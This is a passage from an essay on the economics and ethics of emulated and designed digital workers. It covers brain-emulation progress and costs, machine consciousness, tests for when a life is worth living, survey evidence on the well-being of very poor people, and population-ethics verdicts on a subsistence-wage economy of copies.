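| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Particular circuits, such as one for eye movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for a male and a female | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
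| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain | Nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007 percent of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The male fly map also includes the nerve cord, which brings the total to 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The human sample is a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have finished checking only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

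The largest simulations are not the most faithful. Researchers at Fudan University ran the human one on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024, according to Asimov Press, and needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the mouse model ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and has 26 billion connections. Since researchers have traced so little of the mouse brain, most of those connections must be estimates.

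Researchers have also mapped the wiring of brains more completely than they have recorded what the cells do. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best attempts cover about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains, so anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer much of each cell's behaviour from its structure.

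Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a model reproduces the causes of behaviour in the original brain. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of its virtual fly, which the company described as "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other researchers made a network based on a worm's wiring control a virtual fly's body. After enough training, the worm-based network produced convincing fly movements. A reviewer of their paper, *The digital sphinx*, explains that the model was deliberately absurd. A digital worker that behaved like a particular person might likewise do so from quite different causes, and perhaps with different feelings or none.

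In November 2026, Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Functional MRI, one of the project's two methods, can't pick out single neurons. Even if the model predicted the scans perfectly, it would imitate the brain's activity without reproducing its causes, so it wouldn't be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

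### What a human emulation would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain in enough detail to map its wiring would cost 200 to 300 million dollars. Checking the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars, and the whole project could take 17 years. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report and wrote the Asimov Press essay, now thinks it could be done in five years for about 100 million dollars. Software has reduced the checking about 80-fold. Newer methods also swell the tissue and give each neuron its own colour, so ordinary light microscopes can follow each one.

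Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives similar orders of magnitude. These figures are optimistic, and Schons admits that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later. He also estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about 100 billion dollars at current prices, more than his figure for the entire emulation, so he must be counting on much cheaper methods.

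He expects the first human emulations to be generic, built by combining data from many brains and lacking any particular person's memories or personality. This fits poorly with Hanson's economics, in which a copy of a contract lawyer is valuable because it already knows contract law. A generic brain might first need something like a childhood and a legal education, but its owner would have to pay for them only once and could then copy the graduate.

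Running costs are a separate obstacle. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, and would still be slow because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. If each processor rents for $1 an hour, the emulation costs $20,000 an hour. To compete with a person who earns $20 an hour, its cost has to fall a thousandfold, or halve ten times. At Hanson's assumed rate of one halving every two years, that takes 20 years. Hardware might therefore become cheap enough at about the time Schons hopes the first emulation will be ready, unless more realistic neurons are needed.

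### If designed AI does the work first

Hinton guessed in 2023 that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Even the later date is before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. AI could speed up brain research, but Schons doubts it would change his estimates much, because the work involves handling real tissue in dozens of interdependent steps.

Emulations would then enter a labour market in which designed workers had already pushed wages down to their own running cost. If a designed lawyer needs 20 processors and an emulated one needs 20,000, the emulation costs a thousand times as much for the same work, so no investor would lend it the money for its hardware. A few emulations might still run because scientists wanted to study them or rich people wanted to outlive their bodies, and others might work for customers who insisted on a human mind. But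 there would be no reason to expect trillions of copied people living on subsistence wages.

The argument about wages would still apply to designed workers, but almost nothing based on human psychology would. A designed worker might not get tired or lonely, and we couldn't use the correlation between people's job satisfaction and their performance to draw conclusions about it. Shulman's suggestion that pleasure need not require more resources than pain would matter more, though the designers wouldn't have to give the workers any feelings.

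### Whether software could be conscious

Bostrom and Shulman believe that consciousness depends on carrying out the right kind of computation, whatever the hardware is made of. On this view, a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and so could some AIs with very different designs. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so that her behaviour never changes. If she ends up feeling nothing, either her experience faded while she kept insisting that it was vivid, or it vanished when someone replaced a single neuron. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

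This is a fairly good argument that accurate emulations would be conscious, though running a brain as a program on an ordinary computer goes a step beyond replacing its cells with chips. The argument doesn't apply to a designed mind, which has no parts that match anyone's neurons.

John Searle, whose view Bostrom and Shulman reject, thought that a simulated brain needn't have a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, could also imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer isn't conscious, however human its behaviour. Bostrom and Shulman object that a good theory should help explain why we believe and say that we are conscious. This is hard to do if the theory allows two systems to give the same reports for the same computational reasons when only one is conscious.

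They are less sure about present and near-term AIs, and write that it is "not obvious" whether these are conscious to some degree. They expect the truth to resemble theories such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. An engineer could design a worker with or without such a workspace. On this theory, even Bostrom's rented modules might be conscious if they all received the same broadcasts, but probably not if they only traded in pairs.

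Asking a worker whether it feels pain would give better evidence if the worker were an emulation than if it were a designed AI. An accurate emulation that complained of pain would do so for the same internal reasons as a person. A designed AI trained on human writing, which contains many descriptions of pain, could produce a similar complaint whether or not it felt anything. Even a conscious worker might be unable to feel pleasure or pain, and then its life might not go well or badly in the ordinary sense.

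If copies are conscious, their number matters. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and that running it faster doesn't change the amount. So if 1,000 copies each experience a miserable hour at work, the total is 1,000 miserable hours, even if the copies are identical and the shift takes only a few seconds of our time.

What low wages would mean for the workers' welfare therefore depends on what kind of workers they are.

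| Workers | What follows for the argument |
|---|---|
| Human-like and conscious | They can suffer as we do, so evidence about poor people's lives bears on theirs |
| Altered and conscious | Their lives could be much better or much worse than ours, and low wages alone say little about which |
| Not conscious | No worker is badly off, though people might lose their jobs or their property, and a world with nobody else in it would be empty |
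| Never built | No digital workers exist to be better or worse off, so the question doesn't arise |

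## When a life is worth living, and what is known about the poor

Even if digital workers are conscious and can suffer as we do, anyone who claims that they would be better off not existing has to say where the zero level lies, meaning the level of welfare above which a life is worth living. The usual tests all put a happy life above it and a life of constant agony below it, but they give different results for many lives in between, including some that subsistence wages might produce.

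Dora, a hypothetical emulated accountant, is awake for 16 hours a day. She mildly dislikes 15 of them and enjoys the other, which she spends talking to a friend. She dreads deletion and says she is glad to exist.

| Test | What puts a life above the zero level | Dora's result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience | Probably below |
| Judgement | The person considers her own life good | Above |
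| Continuation | She would rather go on living than die | Above |
| Repetition | She would live the same life again from the start | Unclear |

### Where the tests disagree

The balance test comes from hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. *What is a neutral life like?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a life as a curve that runs above a line in pleasant moments and below it in unpleasant ones. In a neutral life, the area above the line equals the area below it. If each hour that Dora dislikes counts as −1 and the hour with her friend as +5, her day comes to −10. One reader doubts that people can score their feelings accurately this way, since the part of the brain that rates an experience might be separate from the part that makes it pleasant. Two people could then feel the same and give different scores.

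The judgement test needs no arithmetic, because Dora has already said that she is glad to exist. It fits the view that welfare is satisfaction with one's life. The philosopher Michael Plant, whom another reader of the essay quotes, objects that people could then have excellent lives by deciding that they did. Animals that can't form an opinion of their lives would have no welfare, so setting fire to a dog wouldn't be bad for the dog. On this view, a firm could also improve Dora's life by editing her opinion of it, without changing any of her 15 hours.

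The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed the continuation test, which puts the zero level at the point where a person is indifferent between suicide and going on. Dora strongly prefers to go on, so by his standard her life is good.

The repetition test goes back at least to David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which a character suggests asking people whether they would live the last ten or twenty years over again. He expects them to refuse but to hope that the next twenty will be better. The question removes that hope and some of the fear of death, since declining a second life doesn't cut the first one short. Dora might refuse if fear is all that keeps her going, or accept if she is proud of her work. But people find it hard to imagine repeating something without being bored, so they might refuse to relive even a good life, just as many of us would turn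 down a second viewing of a film we loved.

I know of no argument that makes one of these tests the right one for every purpose.

### Why staying alive proves little

The economist Partha Dasgupta rejected Sidgwick's test because death is bad in ways unrelated to how good life is. Somebody in deep misery may avoid suicide because of a religious prohibition, fear of a painful and lonely death, or the thought of betraying family and friends. Evolution has also given us a strong resistance to killing ourselves. *What is a neutral life like?* concludes that a person indifferent between suicide and living on must be well below the zero level. That seems right unless despair has distorted her view of the years ahead, as it often does.

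Dasgupta suggested asking instead which lives we would be willing to create for the sake of the person created. The worst such life would be at the zero level. The philosopher Christopher Cowie points out that this is circular, because the natural way to decide is to ask whether the new person's life would be good for her. Hanson's contract lawyer has the same problem. Her willingness to make a copy can't tell her whether its life would be worth living, because she needs to know that before she can decide whether to make it.

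Selection for a will to live makes a copy's choice to go on living weaker evidence that its life is good. Without that selection, the choice might be more informative than a human's, because deletion can be painless and a copy whose relatives are all still running may not feel that it is abandoning anyone. Suppose half of all workers have lives above the zero level, and 90 percent of those workers and 60 percent of the others would choose to go on. A worker who chooses to go on then has a 60 percent chance of having a good life. If lenders finance only minds with a strong will to live, as Armstrong feared competition would make them do, and the figures rise to 99 and 98 percent, the chance falls to barely above the 50 percent we would have assumed without asking.

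Backups make the evidence even weaker. If an accountant's copies all ask to be switched off after 100 days, a firm can restart each one from the original save on day 99 and truthfully report that none has ever wanted to quit. If a copy does quit early, the firm can restore it from a save made before it decided to, so a count of the workers won't show that it quit.

Better evidence would come from copies that nobody had selected for their will to live, and that could leave in a way no owner could undo. Their spending would also be evidence, because an emulation can pause itself to save the cost of running. A worker that spends its last spare money on another free hour probably enjoys free hours, while one that pauses whenever it isn't working may not enjoy them.

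### Wants that shrink to fit

Another doubt is that Dora's statement that she is glad to exist may reflect adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk to fit what is available. The philosopher Jon Elster called his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A woman who has never been allowed to go to school may say she doesn't want to, but we might reasonably hesitate to conclude that school wouldn't benefit her.

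The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks nearly everyone overrates life. According to *What is a neutral life like?*, he points out that we recall good experiences more readily than bad ones. He also notes that people adapt to misfortunes, such as having to use a wheelchair, and then report much the same attitude to life as before.

People may also not know how much better their lives could be. In a comment on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, a reader says they would take most of their worst days since therapy over most of their best days before it. Before therapy, they had no way of knowing how satisfying life could be. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between one person's 6 out of 10 and another's. It's a weaker reason to think the reader's earlier life was worse than not existing,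 since people can be right that their lives are good without knowing that much better lives are possible.

Many people find it condescending to discount what the poor or disabled say about their own lives. When a wheelchair user learns to enjoy life again, her life really has improved, and she is right to say so. Such discounting has also led outsiders to do terrible things. A reader of *What is a neutral life like?* mentions well-meaning eugenicists who killed many people who thought their own lives worthwhile. In her Tanner Lectures, the economist Esther Duflo describes critics of aid who take deference further, and assume that poor people must have good reasons for decisions that seem bad. She thinks these critics overlook some facts about how people choose.

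I think the charge of condescension is right about people who already exist. If Dora wants to go on living, a stranger's theory about her balance of pleasure and pain doesn't justify switching her off. The charge is weaker when a firm is deciding whether to make a million more of her. The wheelchair user formed her opinion by living with her disability, but the firm may have chosen Dora for her opinion or given it to her. If so, doubting that opinion doesn't insult her.

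### What very poor people report

Economists and psychologists have mostly used the judgement test, because it's the easiest to put in a questionnaire. Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, they were slightly dissatisfied with their lives overall but satisfied with most of the specific parts the interviewers asked about.

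*Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), a blog post that quotes the book *Authentic Happiness*, gives satisfaction scores for poor people in Calcutta on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 is neutral. Their overall satisfaction was 1.93, compared with 2.43 among students at Calcutta University. They scored 2.56 for morality, 2.55 for food, 2.50 for family and 2.40 for friends. Income had the lowest score of any specific area, but at 2.12 it was still slightly positive.

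Biswas-Diener and Diener's later study, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, covers 186 homeless people on the streets of Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was positive in Calcutta and slightly negative in both American groups. The World Database of Happiness, in *Biswas-Diener & Diener (2006)*, lists the sample as purposive, which means the researchers chose whom to approach instead of drawing names at random. The people they found may be more sociable or healthier than those they missed.

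*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger sample. Local researchers interviewed 2,966 farmers, herders, fishers and foragers at 19 sites in 18 countries, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Only 64 percent of the households had received any cash during the study period. The average rating was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala, and four sites averaged above 8.

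In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with a yearly output below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5. Some of the gap comes from the wording. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, and in the latest comparison their answers were about one point lower than answers to a satisfaction question in the same countries. Taking a full point off 6.8 leaves 5.8, only a little above 5.5, though the four highest sites would still be well above it. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of satisfying and unsatisfying experiences, the average was 5.8, against 7.1 elsewhere. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test on so few sites could easily miss a real one.

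Other researchers have found similarly mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier work in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high satisfaction. In the three Indigenous societies studied in *Happy just because*, satisfaction was only slightly above neutral. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) warns against a romantic view of poverty that poor people themselves don't share.

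### Where life stops being worth living

We can't tell from an answer of 5.1 whether a life is worth living unless we know which number marks the zero level. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight attempts to find that number by asking people.

| What the researchers asked about | Respondents | Answer, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
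| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| How much length of life to give up for quality | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
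| The minimum acceptable for an extra year of life | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The mean is 2.82, but an average of answers to such different questions is not very informative. The 1.26 and the 5.30 both come from one pilot by the Happier Lives Institute, so the wording alone can change the answer by about four points.

The average of 6.8 in the small-scale societies is higher than every figure in the table. The Chiredzi farmers' 5.1 is higher than six of the eight figures. If we stretch the 1-to-3 scale used in Calcutta to run from 0 to 10, the slum dwellers' 1.93 becomes about 4.7, which is also higher than six of the eight figures. So most of these surveys imply that the average person in Biswas-Diener and Diener's first sample had a life worth living, even though she was dissatisfied with it.

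The lowest threshold came from the poorest respondents, the 70 people in Ghana and Kenya. They may know from experience that a hard life can be a good one, or they may have lowered their standards to fit their circumstances. They may also have been thinking about how bad it is to die, since the question mentioned dying. If the badness of dying mattered a great deal, we'd expect the 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK to set a clearly higher threshold for non-existence than for death, and their thresholds differ by only 0.15. But they were asked about policies for other people, so they had no reason to feel afraid.

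Dupret and Plant explain why theory doesn't settle the number either. If it's 5, extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 would be bad for them. If it's 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can answer −1. A hedonist could still defend 5 on a scale of happiness, where it means being neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale of satisfaction, people may be entitled to set their own threshold. Dupret and Plant suggest both views could be right, if someone whose life satisfaction is 2 typically feels about as much happiness as unhappiness.

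For a digital worker with a satisfaction of 4, the choice of zero level determines whether its life counts as worth living. Each year of its life is worth +1.5 points if the zero level is 2.5, and −1 if it is 5.

### Hours people would rather skip

The balance test needs a record of how people feel from hour to hour. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. Because they don't have to sum up their whole lives, flattering memories distort their answers less.

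According to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, three psychologists asked 8,500 people whether they would skip to the end of whatever they were doing if they could, with the same result but without the experience. Somebody making tea, for example, would suddenly find herself drinking it. On average, people would have skipped about 40 percent of their waking hours. *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), a blog post about the study, puts this at 23 years of an American adulthood. The blogger found that the study was unpublished, so outsiders can't check its methods.

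The blogger infers that the skipped hours were worse than nothing. Some probably were, but people might also skip a neutral hour because it adds nothing, or a pleasant one because they're impatient for dinner. A person who skips 40 percent of her time also keeps the other 60 percent, so her life as a whole passes the balance test unless the bad hours are much more intense than the good ones.

The implication for a worker like Dora depends on which hours people would skip. Suppose they work eight of their 16 waking hours and would skip half of their work and 30 percent of the rest. They would then skip 40 percent of their waking hours, and someone with the same tastes who worked 15 hours would skip 49 percent. If people would instead skip 80 percent of their work and nothing else, the total would still be 40 percent, but the 15-hour worker would skip 75 percent.

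A copy would avoid some of the worst human hours. Christian Krekel, of the London School of Economics, used experience sampling to estimate what avoiding unpleasant time is worth: £8.40 for an hour of commuting, £12.20 for an hour of waiting, and £17.20 for an hour stuck in traffic or otherwise waiting on the way to work. A copy in a virtual office doesn't commute, and since it has to pay for every hour it runs, it would save money by pausing instead of waiting.

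Tedium could still matter more than its share of the day. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* discusses digital minds that might experience far more felt time than we do in the same number of seconds, so that a few seconds of pain for them would be like hours of pain for us. Even at human speed, dull hours seem to drag. If felt duration is what matters, Dora's 15 hours of bookkeeping count for more than 15 hours, and the hour with her friend counts for less than one.

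### Hanson's argument from history

Hanson points out that living near subsistence used to be normal, for animals as well as people. He has also defended poor lives by remarking that poor folks do smile. Together these points make the argument that most people in history lived near subsistence and their lives were mostly worth living, so subsistence wages wouldn't make copies' lives worse than not existing.

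Caplan retorted that no middle-class parent would take comfort from this if her own child were going to be so poor. Hanson replied that calling something "worth remembering" isn't the same as telling people not to worry, and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the future he described. On Econlib, Caplan accused Hanson of regularly presenting the age of em favourably, then retreating to neutral description when challenged.

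Caplan may be right about the tone, but his example doesn't bear on the zero level. The parent is comparing her child's prospects with a comfortable life. She could be heartbroken that her daughter will be a subsistence farmer and still be sure the daughter's life will be worth living.

The surveys give Hanson some support, since most of the poor people in them report lives that pass the judgement test. His other evidence is weaker. The comparison with animals doesn't help, because nobody knows whether most animals enjoy more than they suffer. Smiles are weak evidence even by Hanson's own account. In *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, Caplan quotes him as saying that visible happiness partly serves to convince our associates that we care about their approval. Workers whose next contract depends on seeming content would have a strong incentive to smile even if they were unhappy.

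Hanson has a better argument about status, which is that poverty hurts less when almost everyone is poor, as most emulations would be. The homeless people in California and Oregon were less satisfied than those in Calcutta, which fits this idea, although the Americans may simply have had fewer friends. Galbraith and colleagues found no strong effect, in either direction, of living among richer or poorer neighbours, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

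### What carries over to copies

The surveys show that people can be satisfied with very little money, and this probably applies to unmodified emulations, whose brains would work like ours. Income does matter to people in rich countries. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults and found that each doubling of income went with about the same rise in how good people felt from moment to moment. But we can't extrapolate from this to a digital worker's wage, because an American with half the income has a worse home and worries more about bills and medical care, while an emulation at subsistence could have a simulated house as good as anyone's.

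People in all three societies in *Happy just because* gave health as a reason for their level of satisfaction, and this reason would carry over well to copies, since a copy without a body would not get physically ill. Interviewers also rarely reach people in the last months of a painful illness, so the surveys miss some of the worst human suffering, of a kind a copy might never experience.

Companionship is harder to transfer to emulations. In the villages that Galbraith and colleagues studied, personal wealth explained about 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction, while a model that also included people's village explained 35 percent. The researchers suspect that social support and trust have a lot to do with the differences between villages. Biswas-Diener and Diener likewise suggest that close relationships kept satisfaction in Calcutta higher than one might expect. In *It's Bliss In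 Belgachia*, Biswas-Diener writes that even sex workers with dismal working conditions often found comfort in their children, their peers and sometimes their husbands. Emulations copied in teams might keep their friends and spouses, but few would have children.

They might also lack the time. The villagers had evenings, slack seasons and festivals, and even a homeless person in Calcutta could spend an afternoon with friends. No survey covers people who have worked for years with only a few minutes a day to themselves, so we can't infer from the high scores how such people would feel. If friendship is what makes poverty bearable, a wage that pays for only 14 minutes a day with a friend could do more harm than one that only prevents people from buying things.

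A copy that exists for a single shift would overstate her satisfaction as well as her leisure, because she would mostly be rating her original's marriage, friends and holidays.

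## Bad in itself or only a missed opportunity

Even if we knew how good each worker's life was, we could still disagree about the economy as a whole. Bostrom calls the agents whose lives we value "eudaemonic". He thinks a world of drudges would be a disaster even if the number of eudaemonic agents did not fall, because the drudges' resources could have supported better lives.

He compares the drudges' world with the best use anybody could have made of those resources, which leaves open whether that world would be better or worse than bare rock. An economy of copies could be positive but wasteful, if its workers' lives are worth living but the same resources could have supported much better ones. It could be empty, if nobody in it feels anything, as in the society of the Mindless Outsourcers. Or it could be negative, if the bad in the workers' lives outweighs the good. Only a negative economy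 is bad in itself, while the other two are missed opportunities.

### The three verdicts in numbers

Suppose we could measure how good a year is for one person, with 0 meaning neither good nor bad. A trillion workers at +1 each would total +1 trillion. If the same resources could have supported 10 billion people at +200 each, the total would have been +2 trillion. Running the workers wastes half of the possible good, but it is still 1 trillion better than running nobody, which wastes all of it.

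Now suppose that 60 percent of the trillion workers are at +2 and the other 40 percent are at −5. The first group adds 1.2 trillion to the total and the second subtracts 2 trillion, so the total is −0.8 trillion and the average is −0.8. Doubling the number of workers while keeping the same mix lowers the total to −1.6 trillion. Growth makes this economy worse, whereas it would have made the economy of workers at +1 better.

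Most workers in the negative economy have lives worth living, and if polled, they would probably say they are glad to exist. Conversely, if 90 percent of workers have a welfare of −1 and 10 percent have +20, most would be better off not existing, but total welfare is +1.1 trillion. So we can't judge the economy by the typical worker's welfare alone.

### How large the waste could be

The figure of +200 is invented, but the waste could be large if a little more income would make a worker's life much better. Near subsistence, free time rises steeply with pay. If the hourly wage doubled, the sleepless worker with 14 free minutes a day would have about 12 free hours, or 50 times as much.

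In the earlier model, where the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of total working hours, doubling the wage means cutting those hours to about an eighth. Each worker would work half as long, so about a quarter of them could stay. Together they would have nearly 13 times as much free time as the whole workforce had before, although the economy would produce only a quarter as much. If free time is what makes these lives good, the larger workforce is a very poor use of hardware. But if the workers love their jobs, as Anna the contract lawyer does, removing three quarters of them could lose more good than it gains.

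The better alternative could be a non-human population. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. They suppose that the energy one human needs for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 times as much life for the same energy, so shutting down contented digital minds to make room for people could also be wasteful.

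A shrinking share of the world's wealth isn't always a loss either. Bostrom accepts that the eudaemonic agents could gain if others increased the total. If they go from owning all of 100 units of resources to owning a tenth of 10,000, they have ten times as much.

### How theories of population judge the two economies

Philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that total by the number of people. Critical-level views subtract a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that amount. The asymmetry is the view that miserable lives count against creating people, while happy lives don't count in favour of it.

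| View | 10 billion at +200 | A trillion at +1 | 60 percent of a trillion at +2, the rest at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +2 trillion | +1 trillion | −0.8 trillion |
| Average | +200 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Critical level of 2 | +1.98 trillion | −1 trillion | −2.8 trillion |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 0 | −2 trillion |

An empty world scores 0, and the mixed economy scores below that on all four views. The views differ on the trillion workers at +1, whose existence is good on the total and average views, bad on the critical-level view with the level set at 2, and neutral on the asymmetry.

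On the average view, the answer changes if other people already exist. Adding the trillion workers to a world of 10 billion humans at +50 lowers the average from 50 to about 1.5, so the workers' existence is bad on this view even if no human loses anything. Creating miserable people can also count as good. In the mixed economy, where the average is −0.8, every new worker at −0.5 raises the average, though that worker would be better off not existing.

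A critical-level theory has a similar problem. If the critical level is 2, adding a trillion workers at +1 counts as −1 trillion, while adding 100 billion workers at −5 counts as −0.7 trillion. By this theory, adding 100 billion miserable lives is therefore better than adding a trillion slightly good ones. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

The asymmetry appeals to many people who have never heard of population ethics. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, illustrate the intuition with a choice between helping a million people in pain and creating 10 million happy ones. On this view we should help the million. But as the philosopher Hilary Greaves has pointed out, it's hard to turn the intuition into a consistent theory. If creating a worker at +1 and creating one at +200 are each exactly as good as creating nobody,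 then they should be equally good, yet creating the one at +200 is clearly better.

The asymmetry also undermines much of the complaint about missed opportunities. If happy lives that nobody creates are no loss, then 10 billion people at +200 who never existed are no loss either, and only those who already exist can complain about the waste. A critic who regrets that the better population was never created has to accept that creating good lives is worthwhile, and therefore has to count the workers at +1 as a gain unless he sets a critical level above +1.

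### Giving suffering more weight

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, which can turn a positive verdict negative. Suppose that 75 percent of workers have a welfare of +2 and 25 percent have a welfare of −5. The average is +0.25, so the workers' existence is good on the total view. If misery counts double, the average becomes −1.

The same thing can happen inside a single life. A worker at +1 might have one point of mild pleasure and no pain, or 11 points of pleasure and 10 of pain. If pain counts double, the first worker is still at +1, but the second is at −9. To apply such a view, we therefore need to know how much pain is included in each net score, and nobody can say how much that would be for a copy that works 23 hours a day.

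Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. *The weight of suffering* (2022) derives a conclusion of this kind from two premises that look much milder:

1. Some group of people in terrible suffering is worse than any number of people whose lives are only just below zero.
2. However many happy people we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough people whose lives are not worth living.

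The second premise implies that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of happy ones, and the first implies that the group in terrible suffering is worse still. So, given some assumptions about how the comparisons combine, no number of happy people can make up for that group. An economy with enough stolen copies under torture would then be bad however contented everyone else was. The total view avoids this conclusion by denying the first premise, because it implies that enough lives at −0.01 add up to more harm than any given number of tortured people.

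Sotala and Gloor also describe an older view, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness is just the absence of suffering. On this view, a person absorbed in stimulating work and craving nothing else is already as well off as anyone can be, so a copy that spent its whole life in that state would lack nothing, even with no free time. Clara, the lawyer who gets no pleasure from drafting but feels an urge to start the next clause, would do badly, because her craving counts as suffering.

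### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that for any population of at least 10 billion people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit found this very hard to accept, and in 1984 he called it the Repugnant Conclusion. With the numbers used here, more than 2 trillion workers at +1 would have a higher total wellbeing than 10 billion people at +200.

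Hanson defends the emulation economy by arguing that it would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human ones. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he tells a reader who wants abundance for everybody that this would require strict limits on population, which would give abundance to those who already exist but leave those who don't yet exist in the worst possible poverty. He also suggests that the new era might be far better than ours at preventing the extinction of civilisation.

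If the workers' lives are good, the total view favors creating them over having no workers at all. It gives less support for creating them over having fewer, happier workers. Calling nonexistence "poverty" also assumes that a person who never exists goes without something, which believers in the asymmetry deny.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) offers four lines of argument for it and replies that the case against it rests on an unreliable intuition. One source of bias is that we ask which world we would rather live in instead of which is better, according to *The repugnant conclusion is not a problem for the total view*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. This probably distorts our reaction to Hanson's forecast too. A reader who imagines swapping places with a copied accountant compares the accountant's life with her own,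 but the accountant's alternative may be not existing.

Parfit's own work contains an argument for something close to the conclusion. It starts with 10 billion people at +200 and adds a trillion people at +1 somewhere else, without harming anyone. It's hard to see how this makes the world worse. Next, all 1.01 trillion people are given a life at +3. The total rises slightly, from 3 trillion to 3.03 trillion, and everyone is equally well off, so this looks like an improvement. If both steps are acceptable, 1.01 trillion people at +3 are at least as good as 10 billion at +200. Repeating the steps can take us towards lives barely above zero.

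This argument doesn't fit an economy of competing copies. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009) points out that adding minds is no longer harmless if they reduce the welfare of others. A new copy does this when it lowers the wage of every worker in its trade or takes hardware that an older worker needed.

### Why competition could do worse

Parfit defines his enormous population so that every life in it is worth living and there are enough lives for their total welfare to exceed that of the smaller population. Competition between copies does not guarantee either condition.

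In the same model, copying drives the wage from 100,000 down to a running cost of 1,000. Suppose a worker needs 2,000 a year for a neutral life, and each 1,000 above this adds one point while each 1,000 below it subtracts one. The table shows the results per original worker.

| Workers | Wage | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | +98 | +98 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | +8 | +8,000 |
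| 37,000 | 3,000 | +1 | +37,000 |
| 125,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −1 | −1 million |

Total welfare is highest at about 37,000 workers, but investors have no reason to stop there. Each new copy still earns more than it costs to run, and the investor doesn't bear the loss when the copy lowers other workers' wages. By the time copying stops being profitable, total welfare is far below zero.

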